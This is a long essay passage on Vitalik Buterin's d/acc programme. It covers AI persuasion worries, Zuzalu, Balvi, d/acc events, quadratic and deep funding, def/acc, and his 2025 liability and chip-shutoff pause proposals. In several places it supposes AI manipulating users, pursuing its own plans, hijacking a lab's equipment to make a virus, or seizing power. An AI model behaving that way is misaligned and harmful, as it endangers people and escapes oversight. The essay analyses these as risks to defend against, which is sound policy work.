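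Dai also argued that AI may be better at manipulating people than at protecting them from manipulation. Developers can train an AI to manipulate people by measuring results such as clicks or purchases, but a protective AI has to distinguish manipulation from an honest argument that changes a person's mind, and there is no simple way to measure that. Dai similarly feared that AI could create new ethical problems faster than it helps people think about them, because developers can check an AI's answers in science and engineering and train it on the results, but can't do this in philosophy.

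Wiblin described a related weakness. He said that when a machine finds a flaw in another machine, the owner can usually repair it almost at once, but nobody can reprogram a human being. He was thinking mainly of engineered diseases, though the point also applies to persuasion. Buterin answered that people should use the internet through machines that protect them.

Buterin's model was the cryptocurrency wallet, the program people use to hold and send tokens. One wallet, MetaMask, blocks sites on a list of known scams. Another, Rabby, warns users before they send money to an unfamiliar address and simulates each transaction so they can see the result before approving it. Buterin said Rabby had caught some recent scams. He wanted AI to offer the same protection for everything else people encounter online. Because the makers of an application may profit from exploiting its users, he thought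 this protection should come from businesses that act like a defence lawyer for users and depend on keeping them satisfied in the long run.

Buterin's answer is a good one for fraud, but it leaves most of Dai's objection about persuasion unanswered. Protecting wallets is easier because nearly everyone agrees that having their tokens stolen is bad, and a simulation can show the theft before it happens. A person who has been talked into a political belief does not usually feel wronged, and may be satisfied with the assistant that let the messages through. The assistant would also see everything its user reads, so it would be well placed to manipulate them.

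### Approval without a policy

Wiblin expected e/acc supporters to complain that d/acc would give their opponents an excuse to block anything, since opponents could always say that people should build something else. Buterin thought this was fair and added the opposite worry, that accelerationists would carry on as before and call their own products defensive. He said that good memes need "teeth" and that the people who apply them must care about the goal more than about profit, but he did not say who these people were. He also asked whether this criticism applied only to d/acc or to any effort to improve the world.

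The open letter of March 2023 made a request so specific that anyone could see the AI laboratories did not meet it. Buterin asked developers to be more selective, which is much easier to agree to. Nielsen asked how far OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and venture capital in general were aligned with Buterin's vision, and how they could be made to align with it. A full answer would probably have lost Buterin some of his new admirers.

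Buterin told Wiblin that everyone seemed to agree with the idea, but that he heard two general criticisms. Some people asked who would pay for the defences, and others said the defences would arrive too late if superintelligence was five years away. He returned to the timing problem in 2025.

Wiblin admitted that he could not think of a policy that would make AI safer and also satisfy people who distrust all authority. Buterin suggested exempting any model that runs on consumer hardware. Most of the benefits of open models, such as keeping data private, apply only to models small enough for people to run themselves. British officials he had just met liked the idea of regulating by scale, but he conceded that e/acc companies at the frontier would want their largest models exempted too.

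He also praised Britain for learning to evaluate AI models before regulating them heavily, though he was not sure there would be a clear warning when the time came to act. He thought people would accept strong controls more readily if they came with a bright line. Nuclear weapons inspectors, for example, have intrusive powers, but only over nuclear weapons, and he did not know what the equivalent would be for AI.

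The Center for AI Safety liked the essay but kept its approach to regulation. In the same newsletter, it criticised a light-touch bill in the US Senate because the main provisions would not cover many general-purpose models, including GPT-4, and companies would certify their own compliance.

One LessWrong reader pointed out that d/acc did not unite people who thought that speeding up some technologies was not enough and others had to slow down. Even the ten-year delay that Buterin's poll respondents preferred would only postpone the choice between letting nobody, one group or many groups build superintelligence. Buterin told Wiblin that particular sectors might have to slow down at some point in the next decade, but he did not want to assume either that this would happen or that it never would.

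## The Ethereum community, start-up programmes and funders behind d/acc

At first, the money for the defences came mostly from Buterin himself. He had wealth from cryptocurrency, and the Ethereum community was used to trying out his ideas. He had begun to bring his money and that community together before he had a name for the programme.

### Zuzalu and its offshoots

In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) describes a temporary town that he set up in Montenegro that spring. He wanted something larger than the shared houses where ten or twenty programmers live for months, and longer than the conferences that bring thousands together for up to a week. So 200 people lived at a resort for two months, starting on 25 March. Renting a hundred apartments at once, out of season, made an expensive place much cheaper. The organisers asked about a dozen people to invite others. They also sent an application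 form to Ethereum developers, longevity and biotechnology researchers, and European rationalists, who gather online at LessWrong.

The organisers supplied breakfast, a meeting room that any resident could book, and Zupass, the app that later handled tickets at Devconnect. Residents organised everything else, from lecture series to karaoke. Zupass is Buterin's best evidence that such a place helps people develop technology. It started as clunky software from a hackathon, a short programming contest, and quickly became easier to use because 200 people used it every day and complained to its makers.

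He acknowledged Zuzalu's limits. No country supplied more than a third of the residents, but people from the Ethereum community dominated. About a third of residents were already digital nomads, and the few families with children stayed only for days. Subsidies let in people without much money, though he admitted that they were "still quite elite in terms of their social connections". Even at Zuzalu, people made little use of crypto payments, and nobody considered governing the town through a blockchain. He thought its successors might come to resemble universities or monasteries, which influence the world without transforming it.

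Zuzalu soon had successors, and Devcon's *Building Pop-up Villages that Accelerate Real World Crypto Adoption* (2024) lists ZuConnect, MegaZu, ZuThailand and Edge City among them. A co-founder of Edge City had helped to organise parts of Zuzalu. At Edge City's gathering in Chiang Mai, Thailand, people used encrypted software to find shared interests without revealing their other interests. Edge City also ran the Patagonian gathering where the Holonym Foundation launched its covenant. The *D/acc Community Hub Proposal* was a plan to continue that work in Buenos Aires with meetups, demonstrations and art. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), Buterin returned to the larger idea of new communities, cities and even countries that people join by choice.

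### The Balvi money

Buterin's biggest contribution to defensive technology began in May 2021, when he gave more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, and other "meme tokens" to a Covid relief fund for India. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, put their estimated value at $1.2 billion. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, ran the fund and later returned some of the proceeds for Buterin to spend on research. According to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* (2023), $100 million went to Buterin's chosen projects in January 2022 and another $90 million in 2023, when he added $10 million of his own.

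Buterin's fund for this work is called Balvi. Its focus matches the part of d/acc that deals with disease. He said the 2023 money would go towards long Covid and better air filtration and ventilation, and he hoped clean air could stop airborne diseases as clean water had stopped cholera. Volunteers from Balvi commented on drafts of both his d/acc essays.

People speculating on a token with no obvious use ended up funding research that few investors would have backed. This counts in crypto's favour, but hardly anyone could repeat it. It also left one man to choose the projects, although d/acc objects to leaving important choices to a few people.

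### The d/acc day in Bangkok

The first large d/acc event took place in Bangkok on 14 November 2024, during Devcon, Ethereum's main conference. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists Buterin, Vincent Weisser, "Tim" and "Juan" as the organisers, and gives their goals as exploring the idea, encouraging collaboration and inspiring projects.

By Devcon, the d/acc label covered a wide range of subjects, and most speakers had seven to fifteen minutes. The morning sessions went from brain interfaces and a plan to "solve aging" to proof of personhood, where Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes, shared a panel with Buterin and a speaker on passport proofs. Jay Baxter of X spoke about Community Notes, and Robin Hanson about futarchy, his proposal that voters should choose a society's goals and prediction markets should be used to choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

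After lunch, Buterin spoke about biosafety for ten minutes. The biologist Alina Chan discussed the problems of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists, and the epidemiologist Raina MacIntyre argued that unnatural pandemics are an existential threat. Other speakers discussed clean air and open-source vaccines. Evening talks covered decentralised AI, cryptocurrency in wartime Ukraine and how people might survive a global catastrophe.

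Buterin closed the day with Hanson and the economist Eli Dourado in a half-hour session, *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Both guests were economists with a long interest in how institutions handle new technology, which made them an unusual choice for a crypto conference. In his own talk, *The political economy of d/acc* (Dourado, 2024), Dourado argued that economic history has many examples of people providing public goods privately, and that anyone who wants less risk from AI without central control should study how they did it. His argument is relevant to Nielsen's complaint that Buterin had not explained who would pay for safety.

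Buterin was delighted with the day. In *d/acc: one year later*, he contrasted it with the operas he had to sit through at school, which he found boring but knew he was supposed to appreciate. In Bangkok, he wrote, people from very different fields were really interested in one another's work, and "that alone shows the value of the idea". Their interest shows that the d/acc label can bring together people who get on. It is harder to tell whether anyone then built something they would not otherwise have built, as the organisers' third goal of inspiring projects required.

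Part of the audience already belonged to Buterin's circle. Buterin had thanked Dourado, Weisser and Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, for comments on the 2023 essay. A year later, Dourado was on the closing panel, Weisser was an organiser and speaker, and Benet was a confirmed speaker. Other people also used the suffix independently of Buterin. At the same Devcon, Tuzun (2024) applied it in *d/acc-eth* to existential risks facing Ethereum itself and proposed a new body to reduce them, and another speaker gave a ten-minute talk arguing for cute/acc.

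### From Berkeley to Buenos Aires

ETHSF 2025's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* was held on 13 March 2025 and co-hosted by a university centre for AI and blockchain research. Its stated focus was "expanding the movement and forging alliances". A d/acc Day at the ETHTaipei conference followed.

The alliances grew a little. At the Singapore d/acc Day (2025), on 30 September, speakers came from the government's technology agency, Panasonic and an urban farming company. The Buenos Aires d/acc Day (2025), on 19 November, included a talk on trust by someone from ARIA, a British government research agency, and another on innovation in Bhutan. Both programmes also had returning speakers. Markus Haas presented an Ethereum phone in Bangkok, Singapore and Buenos Aires, and Openwater, which makes open-source medical devices, gave talks with nearly the same title in Singapore and Buenos Aires.

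The Argentine programme leaned towards Ethereum's own technical problems. Most of the morning concerned secure chips and cryptography, and Buterin chaired a panel on the difficulties of building hardware in the open. The afternoon covered disease, farming and wasted food. The programme took place during Devconnect, where d/acc was one of many interests even among Ethereum enthusiasts. Devconnect drew more than 14,000 people and held over 40 in-depth events, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Devconnect Argentina Recap* (2025).

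The only known d/acc event from 2026, the *d/acc Salon*, was much smaller. It was held in the run-up to that November's Devcon in India, and 24 people signed up to discuss what d/acc might mean for the country.

### Sanctuary technology

By then Buterin had moved on to another phrase, "sanctuary technologies", meaning free, open-source tools that let people live, work, talk and manage money under pressure from outside. He used it on 3 March 2026 in a long statement about Ethereum's purpose, which Bankless' *Vitalik* called "a moral manifesto". He conceded that during the political and technological troubles of recent years, Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better". He wanted its developers to see themselves as one group among many building these tools, with the aim of keeping the winner of any struggle for power from winning everything. He also advised them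 not to imitate Apple or Google.

The phrase keeps d/acc's concern with defence and decentralisation but leaves out acceleration. It also implies a more modest goal, since a sanctuary only needs to protect the people inside it, whereas d/acc was supposed to shift the balance between attack and defence across medicine, energy and computing.

Ten days later the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development, adopted the idea in a 38-page mandate. Writing for Blockchain Commons, which works on digital identity, Christopher Allen welcomed the idea but thought Buterin had named a goal without specifying how to build towards it. Buterin's examples included Starlink, the messaging app Signal, Community Notes and AI models that people run on their own machines. Allen pointed out that Starlink depends on one company and Signal needs a mobile number, so somebody else could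 cut off users of either.

Allen preferred the mandate's test of whether Ethereum could carry on if the foundation disappeared. He also warned that the foundation's leadership had turned over twice in twelve months, and that an institution's resolve rarely lasts after the people who first expressed it leave.

D/acc would struggle to pass that test. Invitations to the 2025 events described it as Buterin's "vision". He wrote its main texts, helped to run its first big gathering and directed its largest known pool of research money. In January 2026 he set aside a further 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, for open hardware, private software and biotechnology over the next several years. The ether was worth about $45 million, according to Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects*. One recipient was Vensa, which promotes open chip designs and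 had presented in Buenos Aires. Buterin used his own money because the Ethereum Foundation had entered what he called "mild austerity".

If he had kept all 16,384 ether until 24 November 2026, when ether was trading at $1,673, it would have been worth about $27 million, a loss of almost 40 percent. He may have sold earlier, but a research programme that relies on one person's cryptocurrency depends on its price as well as on that person.

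### Whether crypto users are the right people

Buterin gave several reasons in *d/acc: one year later* for starting with crypto. Crypto users already hold values that d/acc extends, such as decentralisation and resistance to censorship, and they like trying new technology. Their communities also do risky things together instead of just talking, which makes them good places to test tools that only work for groups, such as air-quality networks and systems for catching false claims.

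The technologies also overlap. Many of the largest prediction markets run on blockchains, he noted, and people who keep money in software have an unusually direct reason to want secure computers and verified code.

Zuzalu supports the claim about testing, at least for software, but it is weaker evidence for products meant for the general public. Young people who can spend two months at a resort will put up with a half-finished app, and their approval is little evidence of whether a care home would keep a noisy air filter running.

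The record outside those gatherings is worse. Fortune (2026) observed that Ethereum had promised alternatives to the big technology companies for more than a decade, with billions of dollars behind its projects, and had also produced "legions of mostly fly-by-night imitators". Many people buy tokens because they expect the price to rise. They may share none of the values Buterin attributes to the community, and they have no obvious reason to care about d/acc causes such as ventilation.

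Whether crypto pays for its own protection is a more telling test. The Security Alliance (SEAL) helps defend the Ethereum ecosystem against hackers. Harrison (2026) reported in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* that its latest fundraising was 88 percent behind in November 2026, amid a wave of thefts. People in crypto have the most to lose from weak security, and the thefts were already happening.

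One campaign can fail for its own reasons. Crypto companies may also spend heavily on securing their own code, which would fit the usual problem with public goods. A company gets the full benefit of fixing its own software, whereas intelligence about attackers helps everybody, including competitors who paid nothing for it. If the crypto community can't solve this problem for its own security, it isn't ready to solve it for vaccines.

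Buterin argued that d/acc needs public goods funding more than most programmes do, because many common ways of making money depend on keeping control of a product, and d/acc tries to remove such points of control. In January 2025, the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary, though several Balvi grantees had built successful businesses on open source.

He took two objections seriously. Governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning, and committees tend to fund what sounds good and to favour insiders. He wanted rules that would decentralise funding decisions while keeping them accurate.

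### Quadratic funding

The best known of these rules is quadratic funding, which Buterin helped to develop and which Gitcoin uses to divide its grants. Many people make small donations, and a large donor supplies a matching pot. If n people give a project the amounts c₁ to cₙ, the rule sets its total funding at

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Suppose 100 people give $1 each. The square root of each donation is 1, the roots add up to 100, and the project receives 100², or $10,000. Donors supply $100 of this and the pot supplies the other $9,900. If one person gives the whole $100, the square root is 10 and its square is 100, so the project gets no match and receives only the $100 donated, a hundredth as much.

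The reason for using this formula, rather than some other bonus for popularity, is that it makes spending that is worthwhile for the group worthwhile for each donor too. Suppose each of those hundred people gains one cent of benefit from every extra dollar the project spends. Together they gain a dollar, so the dollar is just worth spending. Without matching, nobody would give it, because the donor would lose a dollar to gain a cent. Under the formula, if one of the hundred adds a cent to a $1 gift, the total rises by about a dollar, so the donor gains about as much as they gave.

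In practice the matching fund is never big enough to pay every match in full. Suppose a second project receives 25 gifts of $4. Its total is (25 × 2)², or $2,500, including a match of $2,400. The two projects then need $12,300 in matching money. If the donor has put up $1,230, one option is to give each project a tenth of its match, or $990 and $240. The projects keep their ranking, but an extra cent now brings in far less than a dollar, and the argument about incentives no longer holds exactly.

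Fraud is a bigger worry. If someone divides a donation of D dollars equally among n accounts, the formula gives

(n × √(D/n))² = n × D.

One person with $100 and a hundred false identities can therefore claim the full $10,000. Real people can exploit the formula similarly by agreeing to support each other's projects. The risk of false identities is why Gitcoin and its users care so much about proof of personhood, and why a market in $35 identities is a problem for them.

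Even honest donors can fund the wrong projects. Buterin reported a common complaint that the system soon becomes a popularity contest, with projects spending much of their time campaigning. Apps that people see every day do well, while the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. His example was the archetypal program "maintained by a guy in Nebraska". The same problem had appeared in an earlier Gitcoin round, when Twitter influencers came out on top.

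Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, tried giving the decision to a smaller group of expert badge holders. This reduced the campaigning, but Buterin thought it increased the value of being friends with a badge holder.

### Deep funding

Buterin's later proposal, deep funding, tries to get money to little-known maintainers of widely used software by asking jurors easier questions. People are bad at judging how much something is worth to humanity. In an experiment he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding instead asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third thing, and by how much.

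The answers show who depended on whom. Suppose a donor gives $1 million for the software behind a network, and jurors judge that program A contributed three times as much to it as program B. A is allocated $750,000 and B $250,000. If jurors also judge that a third of A's success came from a small library it uses, the library's maintainer receives $250,000 of A's share without having to campaign for it, and A keeps $500,000.

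If a program relies on 100 others, jurors could be asked about 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs for that program alone. Each juror therefore considers only a small random sample and can spend a long time on each question. Anyone may enter an AI model that estimates all the values on the map, including those the jurors never saw. The mechanism then combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers.

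Suppose jurors put A's share at 75 percent, while two models estimate it at 70 and 90 percent. Giving the models weights of three quarters and one quarter reproduces the jurors' answer, because 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 90 = 75. When jurors give many answers, no combination of weights will fit them all, so the mechanism looks for the closest fit. Buterin described the result as having a market of AIs as the engine and "humans as the steering wheel".

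The design is attractive because bribing a juror influences only a few questions and no single company's AI decides the outcome. But the competition rewards models for agreeing with the jury, so if the jurors overrate famous projects, the best entry will overrate them too. A contestant could also submit a model that is accurate almost everywhere but overrates a friend's library, and the model's score wouldn't suffer if no juror happened to check that library.

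Errors also multiply down a chain. If jurors overestimate each of three successive links by 20 percent, the project at the end gets about 1.73 times (1.2³) what it should.

Deep funding has a further limitation for d/acc. Software projects record their dependencies, so a map of them is fairly easy to draw. A new method for filtering air has no such record, and a vaccine for a disease that has not yet appeared has not contributed to anything. Deep funding therefore looks better suited to rewarding work that people already rely on than to choosing which defence to build next. In January 2025 Buterin presented it as his latest attempt at a funding mechanism and expected many more to follow.

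Quadratic funding and deep funding also depend on somebody else to provide the money they divide. No formula can fix that, and SEAL's problem was that there was no money to divide.

### Entrepreneur First and def/acc

Outside crypto, the label spread through Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in people before they have a company. He had advised on the creation of the UK's AI Safety Institute and helped lead negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024, after considering what he could do in the private sector, Clifford (2024) announced in *Introducing def/acc at EF* that he would run a small group of founders in London himself, starting in September.

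Clifford argued that people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it ("blunt the spear") or by building better defences ("strengthen the shield"). He did not dismiss regulation, but called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", worth having whatever one thinks about regulation. His questions for founders included how to detect the next pandemic, what governments will need against terrorists with powerful hacking tools, and how a world with billions of AI agents could go well.

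The terms were the same as in Entrepreneur First's other programmes. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a partner and an idea. In return, Entrepreneur First got an option to buy 8 percent of the company for $125,000, which values it at about $1.56 million. It would also invest another $125,000 that converts into shares later, on terms at least as good as the company offers other early investors. The next 12 weeks provided help with fundraising. Clifford also admitted a very small number of existing teams, which received the investment at the start.

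The def/acc founders had unusual access to prominent people. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, opened the programme, and Clifford's advisers included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's vaccine taskforce. Microsoft supplied cloud computing credits.

The results are harder to judge than the terms. There is no well-known list of the companies that came out of the group, so outsiders cannot tell how many survived or whether they protected anyone.

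Because an 8 percent stake is worth something only if the company finds customers, the programme was likely to produce defences that someone would pay for. Banks will pay for protection against hackers, and governments may pay for early warning of an epidemic. "Community notes for everything", which Clifford tentatively suggested, has no obvious buyer. Venture capital can therefore fund some defences, but it does little to fund the public goods that Nielsen and Buterin were worried about.

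### Hackathons run by AI safety groups

AI safety organisations took up Clifford's version in late 2025. From 21 to 23 November, the research organiser Apart Research and the course provider BlueDot Impact held a def/acc hackathon online and in several cities. Participants built prototypes to protect people from AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological threats. Apart Research's *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* offered $10,000 in prizes and a paid trip to London for the best teams. Its statement that the strongest answer to technological risk is "often more technology" came almost word for word from Clifford.

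BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025) advertised more than 70 builders at the London site and over 1,000 worldwide. Local turnout varied widely. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), a one-day event in San Francisco, drew 156 people, while AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* drew 13 and the Montréal site drew five. The sponsors included Halcyon Futures, which backs people working on AI security, and Prime Intellect, a decentralised AI company co-founded by Weisser, so the two branches of the movement were still connected.

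A prize fund of $10,000 for a thousand people is tiny beside the Balvi money, and a weekend is long enough to build a demonstration but not a reliable defence. The events were probably more useful for finding people who might go on to start something. The same two groups organised another hackathon with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in April 2026, for which Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues expected more than 100 teams (*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, 2026). The organisers named that event after its subject instead of using the d/acc label.

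### Defence without decentralisation

Clifford quoted and recommended Buterin's essay, but his definition of def/acc does not mention decentralisation. Although he asked founders how technology could preserve human agency, the programme did not require defences to work without a central authority, and in several of his examples he assumed that governments would use them.

The difference is easiest to see with AI models. Before the November hackathon, Zainab Ali Majid of Asymmetric Security gave a talk on protecting model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. According to the announcement for *HackTalk with Zainab Majid*, AGI would make these weights "the most valuable intellectual property on Earth". Protecting them from theft is plainly defensive, but it also keeps them with the company that owns them. At d/acc day in Singapore two months earlier, one speaker had explained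 how to adapt open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

Either approach can be right. If a model could help someone make a lethal virus, restricting access to it may save many lives, and publishing it cannot be undone. But a person who asks only whether a technology is defensive will approve of the restriction without considering who controls access.

Buterin described this risk in *d/acc: one year later*. He thought people who want defence but do not care about decentralisation forget that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and he cited Covid as evidence. He argued that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and that compulsory measures then provoked a political backlash that could last for decades. The claim about the pandemic's origin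 remains disputed, but the slow recognition of airborne spread is a good example, because a mistaken authority delayed the defence that Buterin was funding.

He also criticised people who supported decentralisation but dropped the focus on defence. Some of them used the d/acc label while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". He argued that if attacking stays easy, spreading power around leaves everyone in constant danger until someone offers protection and takes permanent control.

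Def/acc's narrower definition makes it easier for governments to adopt. In *Securing the Interface*, Moulange writes that governments find restrictions on AI unpalatable at best, and that many turn instead to defensive acceleration, using advanced AI to strengthen their own security. He lists it alongside slogans such as "Sovereign AI!" A government that takes this approach can end up with better defences and more power. Under Buterin's version, it would have to fund protections that also work against the government itself.

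## The January 2025 revision, with liability rules and a hardware pause

Most of the defences that d/acc's supporters were funding would take years to build, and many people in AI safety doubted there was enough time. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. His critics agreed that people could just build good things if strong AI were 50 years away, but they thought AGI might be three years away and superintelligence might follow three years later. In that case, they argued, governments would also have to slow dangerous kinds of AI, with regulations strong enough to upset powerful people.

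Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered little more than "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He gave a fuller answer on 5 January 2025 in *d/acc: one year later*. He wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty, and considered what regulation he would support if the danger were great and only five years off. He would first support making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would support building a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

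### Removing one part at a time

Before he turns to policy, Buterin explains d/acc by imagining it without each of its main parts.

Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised e/acc. This leaves everybody open to attack and does nothing to stop AIs from disempowering humans as a whole. Spreading AI among many owners affects which people control it, but doesn't help if nobody can control it.

Without decentralisation, people accept central control for the sake of safety, although the central authority may itself cause the disaster. In Buterin's extreme case, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He sees a milder, more common form in biotechnology, where companies keep food and vaccine research closed to public scrutiny.

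Without acceleration, d/acc becomes an attempt to slow technology or shrink the economy. Buterin thinks delay is extremely harmful. He also thinks it is unstable unless a government is totalitarian, because whoever cheats most and finds deniable ways to advance will get ahead. He allows some exceptions, saying that Europe has healthier food than America and that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he doesn't think such restraint can last forever.

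The exercise distinguishes d/acc from related positions, but it does not show that combining the three parts fixes the weaknesses of each pair. Buterin's argument about cheating also applies to his own proposal, since a pause is a form of slowing down. To meet that objection, the pause has to be short and hard to evade.

### Doubts about AI law

The main AI bill of 2024 was California's SB-1047, which the state's governor vetoed that September. It would have required developers to take safety-testing measures before releasing a model that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing one. It would also have made them liable if they took too little care. Opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them.

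He came to think the bill's real problem was that it fitted the technology of 2024 too closely. By the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model, V3, for $6 million. Developers of newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting spending from training the models to running them. Regulators who used training budgets to identify dangerous models could miss both kinds.

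Buterin's second doubt was that a government's safety laws will normally exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He thought militaries were the most likely source of a superintelligence catastrophe, because their record in biological research shows that they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. He wanted rules that would minimize both problems.

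### Who should pay for the damage

Liability appealed to Buterin because it does not require lawmakers to predict the technology. A court can ask who caused the damage, regardless of what kind of model they used. The effect of a liability rule depends on whom it makes responsible, and he considered four groups.

Buterin's first choice was to hold users liable, because they decide what to do with a model and its developer may not know what that will be. He argued that users who had to pay for any harm would want AI that reliably does what they ask, which he compared to a robotic suit for the mind, and would avoid AI that pursues plans of its own. He also thought user liability would give companies less reason to keep their models closed, check every customer's identity or shut out whole regions.

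The obvious objection to holding users liable is that many are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replied that the average customer of an AI company has enough money to be worth suing, so companies would still have to build products that protect customers from lawsuits. But he accepted that somebody with money must have a reason to take care, either the deployer, who offers the AI as a service, or the developer, who built it. Holding deployers or developers liable doesn't work well for open models, though he expected the most powerful models to be closed.

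Buterin suggested treating liability as a "tax" on control. People could build things they do not control, but those who keep control should have to use some of it for society's purposes. This is fair to a company that publishes a model and cannot see what strangers do with it. But it also gives companies a reason to give up control, which is dangerous if the model should not be published.

The fourth and most original group Buterin proposed making liable consists of people whose equipment an AI takes over and uses to do catastrophic harm. If an AI hacked a laboratory's DNA synthesiser to make a virus, for instance, the laboratory would owe damages. The rule would give everyone who owns dangerous or poorly secured machines a reason to protect them, even if they never use AI. Buterin saw it as a way to get defences installed across the economy without having a regulator choose them.

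However, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so liability gives it less incentive to prevent the largest harms. If a company's equipment has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping an AI do $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year, and removing the risk is worth up to that amount. But if the company is worth only $100 million, its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. Liability cannot be enforced after human extinction, though, and Buterin conceded that it does not restrain militaries or anyone else above the law.

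### Three signatures a week

If something more "muscular" proved necessary, Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He called this a soft pause. Simple versions would require owners to register AI hardware and prove its location, so that governments could find it and order it shut down. He preferred building a shutoff mechanism into the chips themselves.

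Manufacturers would equip each industrial AI chip with a small security chip. Every week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each digitally sign a message allowing AI hardware to run. The security chip would check for all three signatures before letting the machine continue, so if any body refused to sign, every machine would stop when the current week's permission ran out.

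The message would not be specific to any device, so the same three signatures would work on every chip in the world, and anyone who had them could pass them on. A body could not keep its own country's machines running without authorising rival countries' machines too. The chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it even harder to secretly authorise only some machines.

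Companies already use the basic technology. The think tank CNAS (2024) points out that security hardware prevents people from installing unauthorised applications on iPhones and lets Google check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Ammann's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a mechanism closer to Buterin's proposal, "offline licensing", under which a chip needs a licence to operate. A regulator could grant such licences to some owners and refuse others, which Buterin wanted to make impossible.

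He expected the switch to do developers little harm until somebody used it. It would cover only industrial hardware, so nobody would have to put spy chips in laptops or coerce small countries. He thought the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending it to consumers. He also thought a limit on hardware would stay effective longer than SB-1047's limit on training costs, because the quality of AI had depended heavily on computing power through several generations.

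Buterin's case also relies on people using the time well. He wrote that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency, but gave no evidence for the figure.

### How much a cut would undo

A reduction of 90 percent sounds close to abolition, but AI computing power grows so fast that it would undo only a few years of growth. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, a cut of fraction c takes the world back t years, where

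2.5ᵗ = 1 / (1 − c), so t = log(1 / (1 − c)) / log 2.5.

A 90 percent cut leaves a tenth of the total, so t is 1 / 0.398, or about 2.5 years. A 99 percent cut leaves a hundredth, so t is about 5 years. Both periods are approximate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which would shorten them slightly, and sales grew even faster in 2023.

By the same calculation, manufacturers would have to start early. If every new AI chip had the lock from a certain day and nobody altered the older ones, the older chips would make up a tenth of the world's AI computing power after 2.5 years, so the switch could achieve a 90 percent cut. A 99 percent cut would be possible only after about five years, which is too late under the forecast that prompted the proposal, AGI in three years. Even the 90 percent cut would be ready in time only if nearly everything went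 well, because engineers would first have to design the locks and governments would have to agree on them.

Better methods would also weaken the effect of the cut. Suppose researchers learn each year to get the same result with a third of the computing power. After two years, the remaining tenth of the hardware could do 90 percent (0.1 × 9) of what all the hardware could do before, and the pause would have almost no effect. After a 99 percent cut, the figure would be 9 percent. In practice, methods would improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But people could also keep finding better ways to use the models they already had.

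Restarting could be as dangerous as stopping. If factories kept increasing production and the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 6.25 times as large after a two-year pause. Turning it all on would raise the amount in use from 0.1 to 6.25 times the original level, a roughly 60-fold jump within a week. Buterin had warned in 2023 that the first AI to make a sudden jump might seize all power. The three bodies could soften the restart by signing for only one week in ten at first, then more often, but the essay does not discuss how to end a pause.

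Alternatively, buyers might stop ordering chips. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against pauses in general. It predicts that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in investment and progress, because momentum is hard to recover once investors are scared. Even an unused switch might worry them. This is a real drawback, though people who want time to prepare might welcome slower growth afterwards.

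The cut would also affect many people who are not developing frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that frontier AI probably uses less than half of all AI computing power. A narrower approach is to block only very large training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that limits the number of calculations in a run, alongside chip registries and export controls. They accept that better algorithms will keep making the limit obsolete, and suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. They also admit that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that alter hardware, are not ready to use. Buterin's switch would not need a panel to decide which runs are dangerous, but it would stop harmless work too.

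### Who holds the keys

The three bodies would have a power over industry that no institution has today. Buterin did not name them or explain who would appoint their leaders. Under his rule, any one of them could stop everything, and a powerful state could put pressure on one because most international bodies depend on governments for money and staff.

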